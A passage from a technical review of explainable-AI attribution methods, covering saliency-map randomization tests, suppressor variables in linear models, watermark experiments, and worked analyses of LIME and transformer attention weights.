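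For example, three pixels with brightness 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 might get scores of (0.9, −0.5, 0.1) from one gradient and (−0.9, 0.5, 0.1) from another. The rank correlation between the two sets of scores is 1 if the signs are ignored, because the rankings are identical, but −1 if the signs are kept, because the order is reversed. Over many pixels with random signs, the agreements and reversals cancel, so the signed correlation is close to zero.

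In the second test, the researchers randomly shuffled the labels in a training set and trained a network until it had memorised more than 95% of the shuffled labels. They compared its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels. The test covered only small networks that classified handwritten digits or pictures of clothing, so it gives no direct evidence about Inception v3. The gradient and GradCAM maps changed again. This time the guided backpropagation map changed too, although it still highlighted most of the digit. The maps from gradient times input and integrated gradients changed mainly in sign, and the digit remained easy to see.

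### Objections to the randomization test

The signed comparison answered the objection Sundararajan and Taly had raised to the earlier workshop paper by Adebayo and colleagues. Sundararajan and Taly also blamed the way people draw the maps. When they drew positive and negative scores separately, the trained network's map highlighted whole strokes of a digit, while the random network's map was disjointed. Software also usually stretches each map to the full range of brightness, which hides that the scores from integrated gradients add up to almost zero in a random network. Both sides agree that the usual drawings can mislead people.

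Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, point out that a handwritten digit is the only thing in its image. A correct map for a trained network highlights the digit, and a random network's map may well do the same, so the two maps can look alike even if the method is highly sensitive to the weights. ImageNet photographs often show one centred object, so they may have the same problem.

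To avoid it, they designed tasks in which a trained network should look at only part of the image. In one, they placed two small photographs in each image, for example an espresso and a baboon, and the correct label depended only on the espresso. They fine-tuned a classifier to about 77% accuracy. Both the gradient and guided backpropagation highlighted only the espresso in this network, but highlighted both photographs in a random network. In another task, they added shapes to handwritten digits and trained one network to name the digit and another to name the shape. Both methods highlighted the digit in the first network and the shape in the second.

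The evidence consists mainly of example maps, but it refutes the claim that guided backpropagation is always independent of the trained weights. It is compatible with the findings of Nie and colleagues, who had already seen trained convolutional layers remove parts of the image. They found that guided backpropagation lacked sensitivity to the class within a single network, whereas Yona and Greenfeld compared different networks. Guided backpropagation can therefore show roughly which parts of an image get through a network's filters without showing why the network chose "panda" over "busby".

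Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) argue in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* that the cascading test also favours noisy methods. Two maps of random noise have almost no similarity under SSIM, so a method that returned fresh noise every time would get a nearly perfect score. Gradients in deep ReLU networks look a lot like noise, which gives them an advantage unrelated to how well they explain the network.

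A good map should also stay partly the same when the test randomizes only the top layers, because the lower layers still respond more strongly to some parts of the image than to others, and the strong responses usually continue to dominate. Binder and colleagues show that if a single unit with random weights receives two equally large groups of inputs, one at least five times as strong as the other, the weaker group has at most about a 6% chance of making the larger positive contribution. In networks with skip connections, which carry activations around a layer unchanged, randomizing one layer may hardly affect the output, and an accurate map should then hardly change either.

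Binder and colleagues compared the randomization test with an occlusion test, which blurs the regions that a map scores highest and measures how far the classifier's confidence falls. Guided backpropagation clearly beat the gradient, gradient times input and integrated gradients, although it had ranked below them in the randomization test. Any map that finds the main object should do fairly well on the occlusion test, so this result doesn't show that guided backpropagation explains the choice of class. Binder and colleagues also caution that occlusion produces unnatural images. They accept that explanations should change when the weights do, but recommend using the randomization test only to detect whether changing the weights affects a map, not to rank the methods that pass.

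*A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (Gupta and Arora, 2019) modifies gradient times input by computing a map for every label and keeping a pixel's score only if it is the highest positive or lowest negative score that any label gives that pixel. The method passes by design, because in a random network every label is equally likely to give a pixel its highest or lowest score. With ImageNet's 1,000 labels, only one or two pixels in every thousand keep their scores, so the map is almost blank.

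The modified method therefore passes for a statistical reason that has little to do with whether its map of a trained network is right. Gupta and Arora argue separately that its maps of trained networks should still be useful. The scores for the predicted label have to add up to roughly that label's output, which is much larger than the outputs for other labels, so the predicted label should win enough pixels. They support this with a simplified model and simulations, and their maps for VGG-19 look about as good as those from the unmodified method.

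### Repaired versions and current use

In *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2024), Hedström, Weber and colleagues tested two repairs to the model parameter randomisation test (MPRT) that they had proposed in a workshop paper, *Sanity Checks Revisited* (2023). The first, Smooth MPRT, averages each map over 50 noisy copies of the image before comparing it. This slightly reduces the advantage of noisy methods. On VGG-16, the largest gap in SSIM between methods shrank from about 0.38 to 0.34.

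The second, Efficient MPRT, doesn't compare the two maps directly. It measures the complexity of a map by the entropy of its scores, which is high when they are spread evenly over many values, and reports how much the complexity rises after one randomizes the whole network:

score = (complexity after − complexity before) / complexity before

This version placed guided backpropagation above the gradient and SmoothGrad, again reversing the 2018 ranking. The image recovery that Nie and colleagues described may explain this. Guided backpropagation returns a few patches from a trained network and the whole image from a random one, so its maps could become more complex without explaining any decision. In some settings, GradCAM, SmoothGrad and epsilon-LRP scored slightly below a control that assigned scores at random, which suggests a problem with either the methods or the measure.

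Hedström and colleagues also rated the reliability of all three versions of the test in 16 settings by checking whether results stayed stable under small disturbances and changed under large ones. The original version never came first, but no version scored above 0.74 out of 1. Randomizing the network changed the output of every attribution method they examined to some degree, so all of them, including guided backpropagation, pass a test of only whether the weights have any effect.

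The test is still in regular use. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of evaluation methods, lists it as a standard metric, and *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI* (2025) applies the Efficient version to satellite and aerial images. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes the weight and label tests as necessary but not sufficient. A typical recent use is in *Keeping Parts Honest* (2026), which explains image classifiers by the contributions of object parts. Replacing the learned class prototypes with random ones reduced accuracy on bird photographs from 92% to 1.5%, and the rank correlation between the old and new explanations fell from 1 to 0. This shows that the explanations depend on the prototypes, but not that the original contributions were correct.

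Researchers have only partly addressed the criticisms. *Playing the network backward* (2026) drops SSIM, citing Binder and colleagues, but keeps a rank correlation that ignores signs. The paper also tests LIME and KernelSHAP, which hide parts of an image and record how the output changes. On a fully randomized ResNet-50, hiding parts of the image no longer changed the output, so both methods gave every part the same score. A rank correlation is undefined for such a map, so the paper sets the similarity to zero by convention, which counts as a pass.

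## A linear classifier with an input that only cancels noise

The weights of a linear model show how its output responds to each input, so it is tempting to read them as a guide to which inputs carry information about the target. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2014), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, gave a two-input example in which this goes wrong. The target is z, and the inputs are:

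- x1 = z + η
- x2 = η

Here η is noise unrelated to z. On its own, x1 predicts the target imperfectly, and x2 does not predict it at all. But x1 − x2 = z, so a linear model with weights (1, −1) predicts the target perfectly. An input like x2, which helps only by cancelling noise in another input, is called a suppressor variable. A sound engineer can remove noise in much the same way with two microphones, one near someone talking on a busy street and one that picks up only the traffic. Subtracting the second recording from the first leaves the voice.

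### The Gaussian version

In *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023), Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues generalized the example so they could derive what many methods return. The target z is 1 or −1 with equal probability. The input x1 is z plus normally distributed noise with standard deviation s1, and x2 is pure noise with standard deviation s2. The two noises have correlation c, so x2 usually cancels only part of the noise in x1.

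The best possible classifier computes f = w1·x1 + w2·x2 and predicts 1 if f is positive. Its weights are proportional to (1, −c·s1/s2). The factor c·s1/s2 is the slope of the line that best predicts x1's noise from x2, so the classifier subtracts the predicted noise from x1. If c is zero, x2 doesn't help predict the noise, and its weight is zero.

With c = 0.8, s1² = 0.8 and s2² = 0.5, the slope is 1.012. Scaling the weights to unit length gives about (0.70, −0.71), so the irrelevant input, x2, has the larger weight. Including x2 still raises accuracy from 87% to 97%. The imbalance is much greater with c = −0.8, s1² = 1 and s2² = 0.15, where the weights are about 0.44 and 0.90. Keeping only the higher-scoring input would then retain the suppressor and discard the input that carries the signal.

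### What the methods return

The table applies the formulas to the classifier with weights (0.70, −0.71). Scores that depend on the input use (2, 1), where f is 0.69.

| Method | What it computes | x1 | x2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Change in output per unit of input | 0.70 | −0.71 |
| LIME | Weights of a linear model fitted near the input | proportional to 0.70 | proportional to −0.71 |
| Partial dependence | Average output with one input fixed and the other drawn independently | 1.41 | −0.71 |
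| Marginal SHAP | Shapley values, assuming independent inputs | 1.41 | −0.71 |
| Conditional SHAP | Shapley values, using the correlations in the data | 0.82 | −0.13 |
| Pixel flipping | Rise in squared error when the input's weight becomes zero | 1.02 | 0.25 |
| Permutation importance | Rise in squared error when the input's values are shuffled | 1.91 | 0.51 |
| Counterfactual | Smallest change that reaches the decision boundary | −0.49 | +0.49 |
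| Activation pattern | Covariance of the input with the output | 0.91 | 0 |
| M-plot | Average output over examples with the same value of the input | 0.95 | 0 |
| FIRM | Standard deviation of the M-plot's values | about 0.7 | 0 |
| Shapley values of R², one full model | Weight times the input's correlation with the target | 0.52 | 0 |

Integrated gradients with a zero baseline matches marginal SHAP here, once one corrects the misprinted formula discussed earlier.

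Shuffling x2 raises the error exactly twice as much as removing it. Both error-based methods end the cancellation, but only shuffling leaves x2's own noise in the output. Researchers also use pixel flipping to grade other attribution methods, which penalises any method that gives x2 a score of zero.

The methods that return zero all use the correlation between the inputs. A method based only on the function f cannot use it. The same weights would be optimal for a different dataset, in which the two inputs have independent noise and both differ between the classes. In that dataset x2 is informative, but the gradient is the same.

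Conditional SHAP uses the correlations, but this shrinks the score for x2 without removing it. When it reveals x2 first, the expected output doesn't change, so x2 gets no credit. When it reveals x2 after x1, the expected output changes because x2 shows how much of x1 was noise. The score averages the two orders, so x2 gets half of that change. At the input (2, 0), x2 scores 0.23 although its value is zero.

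The score x2 gets for its contribution to R², the share of the target's variation that a model explains, also depends on whether the method uses a single full model or trains a separate one for each subset of inputs. With a single model, each input's score is its weight times its correlation with the target, so x2 scores zero because that correlation is zero. With separate models, x2 gets a non-zero score because adding it to x1 improves the prediction.

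### Deriving the activation pattern

Haufe and colleagues proposed the activation pattern as a way to interpret linear models. The weights describe how to extract the signal from the inputs, while the pattern describes how the extracted signal shows up in each input. Up to a constant scale, it is the covariance between the input and the model's output. For x2, this gives:

Cov(x2, f) = w1·Cov(x1, x2) + w2·Var(x2)

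The covariance of the inputs is c·s1·s2 and the variance of x2 is s2². Writing α for w1, so that w2 = −α·c·s1/s2, we get:

Cov(x2, f) = α·c·s1·s2 − α·(c·s1/s2)·s2² = 0

In the worked example, both terms are 0.356. The input x2 is correlated with the noise in x1, but the classifier removes from its output exactly the part of the noise that x2 can predict.

The variance of x1 is 1 + s1², because x1 includes both the signal and the noise. Its covariance with the output is therefore α(1 + s1²) − α·c²·s1², or α(1 + s1²(1 − c²)), which is 0.91. The published formula omits the signal's variance and gives 0.20, but the score for x2 is zero either way.

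The same argument works for any number of inputs. The optimal weights are the inverse of the noise covariance matrix multiplied by the difference between the class averages. Multiplying these weights by the covariance matrix undoes the inverse and gives a multiple of that difference, so every input with the same average in both classes gets zero.

The pattern's entry for x2 is exactly zero only if the classifier is optimal. A classifier with weights (0.8, −0.6) subtracts too little noise, so its output has a covariance of 0.10 with x2. The entry is then nonzero, which correctly reflects the noise left in the output, even though x2 is still uninformative about the target.

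### A benchmark with 64 pixels

Wilming, Budding and colleagues (2023), in *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables*, tested the methods on synthetic images of 8×8 pixels. Each image is a weighted sum of three parts:

- a signal, consisting of one blob in the upper left corner and one of opposite sign in the lower left, whose signs flip with the class
- a distractor, consisting of blobs in the upper left and upper right corners, whose strength varies at random
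- correlated noise over the whole image.

The signal and distractor overlap in the upper left. A classifier can cancel the distractor there by using the upper right, which has no link to the class. The paper defines the correct answer as the set of pixels in the two signal blobs.

The researchers generated 100 datasets of 1,000 images at each of five signal strengths, from 0 to 0.08 of the total weight. They trained linear classifiers on 800 images from each dataset and kept 200 for validation. The classifiers performed at chance with no signal and almost perfectly at the highest strength.

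They then measured how well each method's scores separated signal pixels from the rest, using the AUROC, the probability that a random signal pixel scores higher than a random non-signal pixel. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. LIME and two permutation methods levelled off at a median of about 0.6, even when the classifier was almost perfect. LRP and a version of SHAP that accounts for correlations did moderately well. Four methods came close to 1 at the highest signal strength: the activation pattern, FIRM, and PatternNet and PatternAttribution, which extend the activation pattern to neural networks.

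A model may ignore some signal pixels, and an accurate method would then give them low scores. To allow for this, the researchers also measured precision among the highest-scoring pixels, which hardly penalises a method for leaving out signal pixels. The ranking of the methods was similar. The permutation methods and LRP gave the distractor's corner more importance than the lower left corner, which contains signal but no distractor.

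The pattern does well partly because of how the benchmark defines importance. A pixel counts as important if it is statistically related to the class, and the pattern measures each pixel's covariance with an output that closely tracks the class. Computing the covariance with the class labels could do equally well without a model. The PatternNet and PatternAttribution maps for a single image also looked almost the same as their averages over all images, and hardly resembled the image they were meant to explain. Wilming and colleagues suspect that the statistics of the training data dominate these maps.

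### Is the score for x2 a mistake?

A nonzero score for x2 correctly describes the model, because raising x2 by 1 lowers the output by 0.71. A score of zero would hide this dependence from someone debugging the classifier, who needs to know that a fault in x2 would damage its predictions. If the sensor for x2 got stuck at zero, accuracy would fall from 97% to 87%. If x2 kept its usual variation but lost its correlation with the noise in x1, accuracy would fall to 81%, which is worse than using x1 alone.

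The activation pattern can also mislead a debugger in the opposite direction, by giving a high score to an input the model ignores, like BMI in the example from Chen and colleagues. An exact copy of x1 with a weight of zero would have the same pattern score as x1, 0.91.

For someone looking for causes in the data, the score for x2 is a false positive. In the benchmark paper, Wilming and colleagues describe a disease marker whose normal level differs between men and women, while the disease is equally common in both. A model can diagnose more accurately by subtracting the normal level for the patient's sex. A clinician who sees a high score for sex may wrongly conclude that sex affects the risk of disease or, if they already know it doesn't, that the model is unreliable. A counterfactual explanation is similarly misleading because it recommends changing x2, which would change the prediction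 but not the disease.

Haufe and colleagues describe two uses of brain recordings that require different information. A surgeon deciding which tissue to remove has to know where a function originates. A brain–computer interface for a paralysed patient has to extract the patient's mental state as accurately as possible, and a channel that only cancels noise helps it do that.

Wilming and colleagues accept that influence on the output may matter for debugging, but argue that examining the model alone is insufficient even there. The inputs are correlated, so x2 rarely changes while x1 stays the same, and a test that changes one at a time creates inputs unlike any that occur in normal use. This is a good reason to be cautious about what such tests imply for normal use, but it is less persuasive for debugging, which often concerns how a model behaves under abnormal conditions.

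Wilming and colleagues' definition of importance also has a gap, because it requires each important feature to be statistically related to the target on its own. If the target depends on whether two inputs have the same sign, neither input may be related to it individually, though together they determine it. They acknowledge that non-linear tasks need other definitions. They also say that even in the linear case, if x2 contained a small amount of signal, it would be unclear what its score should be, except that it shouldn't be zero.

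Reporting both the weight and the pattern score resolves much of the dispute. An input with a large weight and a pattern score of zero is a suppressor, and an input with a weight of zero and a large pattern score is informative but ignored by the model. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, note that combining a model with separate statistical tests of each feature can distinguish these cases. They also give an example involving fairness, in which a model that predicts reoffending might use race only to remove its influence from other inputs, so deleting race because of its high score could make the predictions more biased.

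### Extending the pattern to non-linear models

A non-linear model has no single set of weights to convert into a pattern. Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, propose PatternLocal, which handles one input at a time. It first uses LIME or a similar method to fit a linear approximation to the model near that input. It then takes training examples, gives more weight to those near the input, and measures how each feature varies with the output of the linear approximation.

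Their worked example has two independent signals, s1 and s2, and noise d. The inputs are x1 = s1 + d, x2 = s2 − d and x3 = d, and the class depends on whether s1 and s2 have the same sign. The function (x1 − x3)(x2 + x3) equals s1·s2, so its sign gives the class exactly. Its gradient is (s2, s1, s1 − s2). At s1 = 1 and s2 = −2, the gradient is (−2, 1, 3), so the suppressor x3 has the largest score.

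The covariance of x3 with the linear approximation is the variance of d multiplied by (w1 − w2 + w3). For this gradient, that sum is −2 − 1 + 3 = 0, and it is zero at every other input too. PatternLocal therefore gives x3 a score of zero.

The derivation uses the covariances of the whole dataset, but giving more weight to nearby examples changes them. In a very small neighbourhood, the examples are spread about equally in every direction, so the pattern becomes proportional to the gradient and x3 again gets a nonzero score. The score for x3 is exactly zero only when the neighbourhood is wide enough to preserve the correlations. In the paper's simulation, the average score for x3 was close to zero.

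Gjølbye and colleagues also tested PatternLocal on XAI-TRIS, a benchmark of synthetic images containing T-shaped and L-shaped blocks on a noisy background. Each task had 40,000 images of 64×64 pixels, and the classifiers were at least 90% accurate. In one non-linear task, the class depends on whether the two shapes have the same sign, and in another, a single shape appears at a random position and rotation. PatternLocal clearly beat the other attribution methods on both. But when the noise was correlated and the shape's position varied, it did no better than simple edge detectors, which benefit from the blocks' sharp outlines.

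PatternLocal had mixed results on brain scans with artificial lesions, where the classifier had to distinguish regular from irregular lesion shapes. One measure was the normalised distance that importance would have to move to match the lesions, so lower is better. PatternLocal scored 0.166, compared with 0.171 for LIME and 0.101 for integrated gradients. When the researchers kept only importance scores above 0.9 on a scale up to 1, PatternLocal did best, at 0.102, compared with 0.166 for integrated gradients and 0.196 for LIME. Even then, 83% of the importance PatternLocal assigned lay outside the lesions, compared with 54% for integrated gradients, whose results varied much more between images.

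The researchers tuned the methods' settings on validation images by comparing maps with the known answers, which nobody has on a real problem. PatternLocal had more settings to tune than its competitors.

### Removing the correlations before training

A suppressor can help only if it is correlated with another input. In *The effect of whitening on explanation performance*, Clark, Karastoyanov and colleagues (2026) therefore tried to remove the correlations before training the model. Whitening replaces the inputs with combinations of them that are uncorrelated and have equal variance. They applied four whitening transformations and a related technique, partial regression, to four XAI-TRIS tasks with 8×8 images. They tested 16 attribution methods on three types of classifier, all at least 80% accurate.

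Sphering, symmetric orthogonalization and optimal signal preservation brought average performance almost up to the level for images with uncorrelated noise. All three transformations keep each new pixel matched to an original one. The improvement varied a lot between attribution methods. Partial regression and Cholesky whitening, which processes the pixels in a fixed order, helped least.

The two-input classifier gave the opposite result. Partial regression was the only technique that reduced the second weight to zero. It replaces each input with the part that the other input can't predict, so the new first input is x1 − (c·s1/s2)·x2, up to scale, which is what the original classifier computes. The preprocessing now cancels the noise, so an attribution for the new model can't show it.

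The new second input is no longer a suppressor either. In the worked example, it is proportional to x2 − 0.28·x1, which contains some of the signal. The model gives it a weight of zero because the new first input already contains everything useful. Someone who stopped measuring the original x2 would still lose accuracy, so the zero weight doesn't show that x2 was unnecessary.

### Watermarks that models did and did not learn to use

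Both sides of the dispute assume that attributions at least reflect what the model has learned. In the main experiment of *Feature salience*, Clark and colleagues tested this with 4,800 photographs of cats and 4,800 of dogs. They added a translucent watermark to some of the images and trained convolutional networks in three settings:

- **Confounded:** 80% of dogs and 20% of cats had the watermark, so it was a clue to the class.
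- **Balanced:** half of each class had it, so it carried no information, but a network might learn to subtract it.
- **No watermark:** the network never saw it during training.

The networks in the confounded setting did use the watermark. Their AUROC for telling cats from dogs was 0.92 on images with the same bias, but fell to 0.79 when the watermark was balanced between the classes. Networks from the balanced setting scored about 0.89 on all three kinds of test image.

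The researchers then applied five attribution methods to each test image with and without the watermark. They divided the average importance in the watermark's area by the average over the whole image. In all three settings, the ratio was about 2 with the watermark and about 1 without it. The watermark's presence explained 45% to 67% of the variation in the ratio, depending on the method, while whether the network came from the confounded or the balanced setting explained only 2% to 3%. The ratio was highest for networks that had never seen a watermark in training.

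Pixel brightness accounts for part of this. When the researchers reversed the encoding so that bright pixels had low values, the watermark lowered the ratio for Gradient SHAP and epsilon-LRP instead of raising it, as expected for methods that multiply by the input. Deconvolution (DeconvNet) and another version of LRP still highlighted the watermark, probably because of its sharp edges.

A second experiment used 30,000 photographs of animals and vehicles and changed the brightness of whole images. Four of the five methods gave more importance to the lightness channel in brighter images, whether or not brightness had been a clue during training.

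High importance on an unfamiliar watermark isn't necessarily wrong, since the watermark can affect a network's predictions. The AUROC of the networks trained without watermarks fell from 0.90 to 0.87 when half the test images had one. The study tested only one type of network, with the methods' default settings. But someone debugging a network could not have told from a highlighted watermark which of the three training sets the network was trained on. The fall from 0.92 to 0.79 is much better evidence that a network relied on the watermark, and measuring that fall required no attribution method.

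## LIME and attention weights on functions with exact solutions

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) explains a model's output without needing access to its weights or gradients. It makes many altered copies of an input, records the model's output for each, and fits a simple linear model, called the surrogate, to the results. The surrogate's coefficients are the explanation. These are hard to predict because they depend on random sampling and several adjustable settings, but researchers have derived formulas for them when the model being explained is a simple function.

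### LIME on tables of numbers

Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Explaining the Explainer*, analysed a slightly simplified version for numerical data:

1. Divide the range of each feature into bins that hold equal shares of the data, usually four.
2. Create new points by picking a random bin for each feature and then a random value within it, following a normal distribution fitted to the data.
3. Run the model on each point, and give the point a weight of exp(−distance²/2ν²), where the distance is to the input being explained. The bandwidth ν sets how fast the weight falls with distance.
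4. Replace each feature of each point with 1 if it is in the same bin as the input's value, and with 0 otherwise.
5. Fit a weighted linear regression that predicts the model's outputs from these ones and zeros.

A coefficient therefore compares feature values inside the input's bin with those outside it. It doesn't measure the effect of a small increase in the feature. Step 2 also samples each feature independently, so the new points have none of the correlations that would reveal a suppressor variable.

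Suppose the model is linear with slopes wⱼ, and each feature has mean μⱼ and standard deviation σ. After weighting, the new points follow a normal distribution whose centre lies between the mean of the data and the input's value, ξⱼ:

- centre: cⱼ = (ν²μⱼ + σ²ξⱼ)/(ν² + σ²)
- variance: s² = ν²σ²/(ν² + σ²)

Garreau and von Luxburg proved that, as the number of samples grows, LIME's coefficient for feature j approaches

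βⱼ = −wⱼθⱼ / (αⱼ(1 − αⱼ))

αⱼ is the share of the weighted distribution inside the input's bin, and θⱼ is s² times the difference between the distribution's density at the bin's upper and lower edges (upper minus lower). The whole expression equals the slope times the difference between the feature's weighted averages inside and outside the bin (inside minus outside).

### The vanishing coefficient

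The example is f = 10x1 − 10x2, with eight more features that the model ignores. At ν = 1, the formula gives about 11.4 for x1, −4.1 for x2 and zero for the rest, and 20 runs of LIME with 10,000 samples each matched these values. The two slopes are equal in size, but the coefficient for x1 is almost three times that for x2 in magnitude because the input's two values lie at different places relative to the bins and the mean. At ν = 0.53, the coefficient for x2 falls to zero but the coefficient for x1 does not.

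A coefficient is zero when the density is the same at both edges of the bin, which happens when the weighted points are centred on the bin's midpoint. If the midpoint lies between the mean of the data and the input's value, some bandwidth will make the coefficient zero. For example, suppose a feature has mean 0, standard deviation 1 and slope 10, and the input's value is 0.5. With four bins, the value falls in the bin from 0 to 0.67, whose midpoint of 0.34 lies between the mean and the input's value.

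| Bandwidth ν | Centre of weighted points | Average inside the bin | Average outside | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.46 | −1.1 |
| 0.69 | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.20 | 1.3 |
| Very large | 0 | 0.32 | −0.11 | 4.3 |

Below ν = 0.69, the coefficient is negative even though the slope is positive.

More samples don't help, because LIME's estimate converges to zero. The random error shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the number of samples. Someone who reruns LIME to check its stability would get nearly the same misleading zero every time.

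Unlike this version, the standard LIME software fits a separate distribution to the data in each bin, and its weights depend only on how many features are in a different bin from the input's. In a follow-up, *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*, Garreau and von Luxburg (2020) showed that for a linear model the coefficient is then the slope times the amount by which the average value in the input's bin exceeds the mean of the other bins' averages. This doesn't depend on the bandwidth, so the bandwidth can no longer make a coefficient zero.

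The number of bins can still change LIME's coefficient. For example, if the data are spread evenly from −10 to 10, the slope is 10 and the input value is 1, then four bins have averages of −7.5, −2.5, 2.5 and 7.5. The input is in the third bin and the mean of the other three averages is about −0.83, so the coefficient is 10 × (2.5 + 0.83), or about 33. With five bins, the input is in the middle one, whose average is 0, as is the mean of the others, so the coefficient is 0. Garreau and von Luxburg tested this on a linear model with ten features and an input near the centre of the data, and changing from four bins to five reduced nearly all the coefficients to about zero.

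This zero is easier to defend than the one caused by the bandwidth, because integrated gradients with an average baseline also gives a score of zero to a feature at its average value. But in both cases, a user would be wrong to conclude from the zero that the model ignores the feature.

### Functions that are not linear

Garreau and von Luxburg also tried their first formula on kernel ridge regression, a smooth non-linear model, trained on Boston house prices with 13 features. They estimated the model's slopes at one input and put them into the formula, and the result roughly matched LIME's coefficients at bandwidth ν = 1. The linear theory can therefore be a fair guide when a function is nearly linear over the region the weights cover, though this result covers only one model at one bandwidth.

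The follow-up shows the agreement failing on a kernel model trained on wine data, where LIME's coefficient for one feature changed sign as the bandwidth varied, even with the standard weights. The bandwidth has no effect on LIME's coefficients for linear functions, but this result shows that it can for other functions.

The standard weights cause another problem because they count the features in a different bin but ignore how far away those bins are. Consider a function of two features that is 1 in a single cell of a 4×4 grid of bins and 0 elsewhere. For an input in that cell, the formula gives each feature a coefficient of 0.32 at the default bandwidth. For an input in the same column but at the far end of the grid, the first feature still gets 0.23, although the function is flat around that input. Garreau and von Luxburg found such artefacts in decision trees too. They also proved that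 a feature the model never uses gets a coefficient of zero, apart from sampling noise, whether or not the model is linear.

### Text and images

For text, LIME deletes random words and fits the surrogate to which words remain. Mardaoui and Garreau (2021), in *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data*, studied models that represent each word by its TF-IDF value, which is high for a word that is frequent in the document but rare in the collection. For a linear model, LIME's coefficient for a word is approximately

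1.36 × the model's weight × the word's TF-IDF value

Apart from the constant, this is gradient times input. The constant exceeds 1 because the software rescales each document's TF-IDF values to a fixed overall length, so deleting some words raises the values of the others. The derivation assumes a large bandwidth and a document in which no word dominates, but the formula also matched LIME's output closely at the default bandwidth of 0.25. In a separate experiment, the coefficient for the word "came" was negative at a bandwidth of about 0.1 and positive above 0.2.

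For images, LIME divides the picture into superpixels, which are patches of similar colour, and randomly replaces some of them, by default with their own average colour. Garreau and Mardaoui (2021), in *What Does LIME Really See in Images?*, proved that for a linear model, a superpixel's coefficient is the sum, over its pixels, of each pixel's weight times the difference between the pixel and its replacement. This equals the sum of the superpixel's integrated gradients with the replacement image as the baseline. Under the default setting, a superpixel of uniform colour always gets a coefficient of zero, because its replacement is identical to the original. A model could therefore rely heavily on a uniformly blue sky to recognise beaches, and LIME would still give the sky a coefficient of zero.

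They also derived LIME's coefficients for a detector that outputs 1 only if every pixel of a certain shape is bright. If the shape lies within one superpixel and the replacement colour is black, that superpixel gets a coefficient of 1. If the shape is spread over k superpixels and the bandwidth is large, each gets a coefficient of about 1/2ᵏ⁻¹. For five superpixels, that is 1/16 each and 5/16 in total, even though removing any one of them changes the output from 1 to 0.

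For smooth models, Garreau and Mardaoui expected LIME to stay close to the summed integrated gradients. To test this, they took the five highest-scoring superpixels from each method on 1,000 images per model, and divided the number on both lists by the number on either. This ratio was 0.99 for a network with one hidden layer and 0.71 for a 12-layer network, both trained on small pictures. For Inception v3 on larger photographs it was 0.35, which corresponds to two or three shared superpixels out of five. Chance would give about 0.05. The expected similarity does not hold for a random forest, because its output changes only in steps. Its gradient is zero almost everywhere, so its integrated gradients are zero, while LIME can still give nonzero scores.

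### What attention weights leave out

A transformer computes attention weights as part of its normal operation, and people often read them as a measure of how much each token (a word or part of a word) mattered. Researchers have argued since 2019 over whether this is justified, mostly on the basis of experiments. Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2024), in *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability*, instead derived formulas for attention, gradients and LIME on the same model, a one-layer classifier that labels film reviews as positive or negative. With a single attention head, its output is

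f = A₁u₁ + A₂u₂ + …

The head gives each token t a raw score rₜ. A softmax converts the scores into attention weights Aₜ by dividing each exp(rₜ) by the sum of the exponentials over all tokens, so the weights are positive and sum to 1. The value uₜ is what the output would be if token t received all the attention.

An attention-based explanation reports only the attention weight Aₜ. This weight is never negative and doesn't include uₜ, so it can't distinguish a word that counts for a positive label from one that counts against it.

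The gradient describes two effects of changing a token's embedding, the list of numbers that represents it. The change alters the token's value and also how much attention the token gets. Multiplying the gradient by the embedding gives

Aₜ(uₜ + rₜ(uₜ − f))

LIME replaces words with a placeholder. If A′ₜ and u′ₜ are the placeholder's attention and value at the same position, the published approximation for LIME's coefficient is

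(3/2)(Aₜuₜ − A′ₜu′ₜ)

The derivation assumes that no word repeats and that the document is long but fills only a small part of the model's input window.

This last formula is wrong when every token, including the placeholder, has the same value u. The output is then u whatever LIME replaces, so every coefficient should be zero, but the formula gives 1.5u(Aₜ − A′ₜ). The proof ignores that a given word is more likely to remain when LIME replaces few words, which turns a constant of 1 into 3/2. It also omits the small changes in attention to all the other positions, which add up over the whole window. Correcting both errors gives a coefficient of approximately Aₜ(uₜ − f) − A′ₜ(u′ₜ − f), where f is the typical output on the altered documents. Lopardo and colleagues nevertheless report a good match between their formula and LIME's output on film reviews. Their main point also still holds, since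 LIME and the gradient both take account of a token's value and attention does not.

A model with three tokens shows how much this matters. The tokens' raw scores are 1.79, 1.10 and 0, and the model's output is 0.2. The fifth column gives Aₜuₜ, the term that the gradient and LIME formulas share, and the last column gives the actual effect of including the token rather than deleting it.

| Token | Attention | Value | Gradient times input | Attention times value | Effect on the output |
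|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0 | −0.22 | 0 | −0.30 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 2 | 1.19 | 0.60 | 0.77 |
| 3 | 0.1 | −4 | −0.40 | −0.40 | −0.47 |

Attention ranks the tokens in the wrong order, with the least influential one first. Deleting that token raises the output from 0.2 to 0.5, because its attention passes to the other two. Gradient times input gets the sign of this effect right. Lopardo and colleagues, however, describe a token like this as having no influence, because its value is zero, and count it in LIME's favour that their formula gives it no credit.

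With several heads, the user also has to decide how to combine their attention weights. The average and the maximum are both common and can give very different results. In one review, both ranked "popular" as the most important word, but neither LIME nor any gradient method did. Every method gave "questionable" a high score, but only LIME and gradient times input showed that it counted against a positive label.

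The formulas cover one layer without the extra non-linear steps of a full transformer. Lopardo and colleagues also trained a classifier with six layers and six heads, which was 82% accurate. On one negative review, LIME's coefficients had a correlation of −0.42 with the average attention in the first layer, or 0.67 when the coefficients' signs were ignored. This fits the one-layer result that attention contains some information about the size of a token's influence but none about its direction, though a single review is little evidence.

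### Why one score per token is not enough

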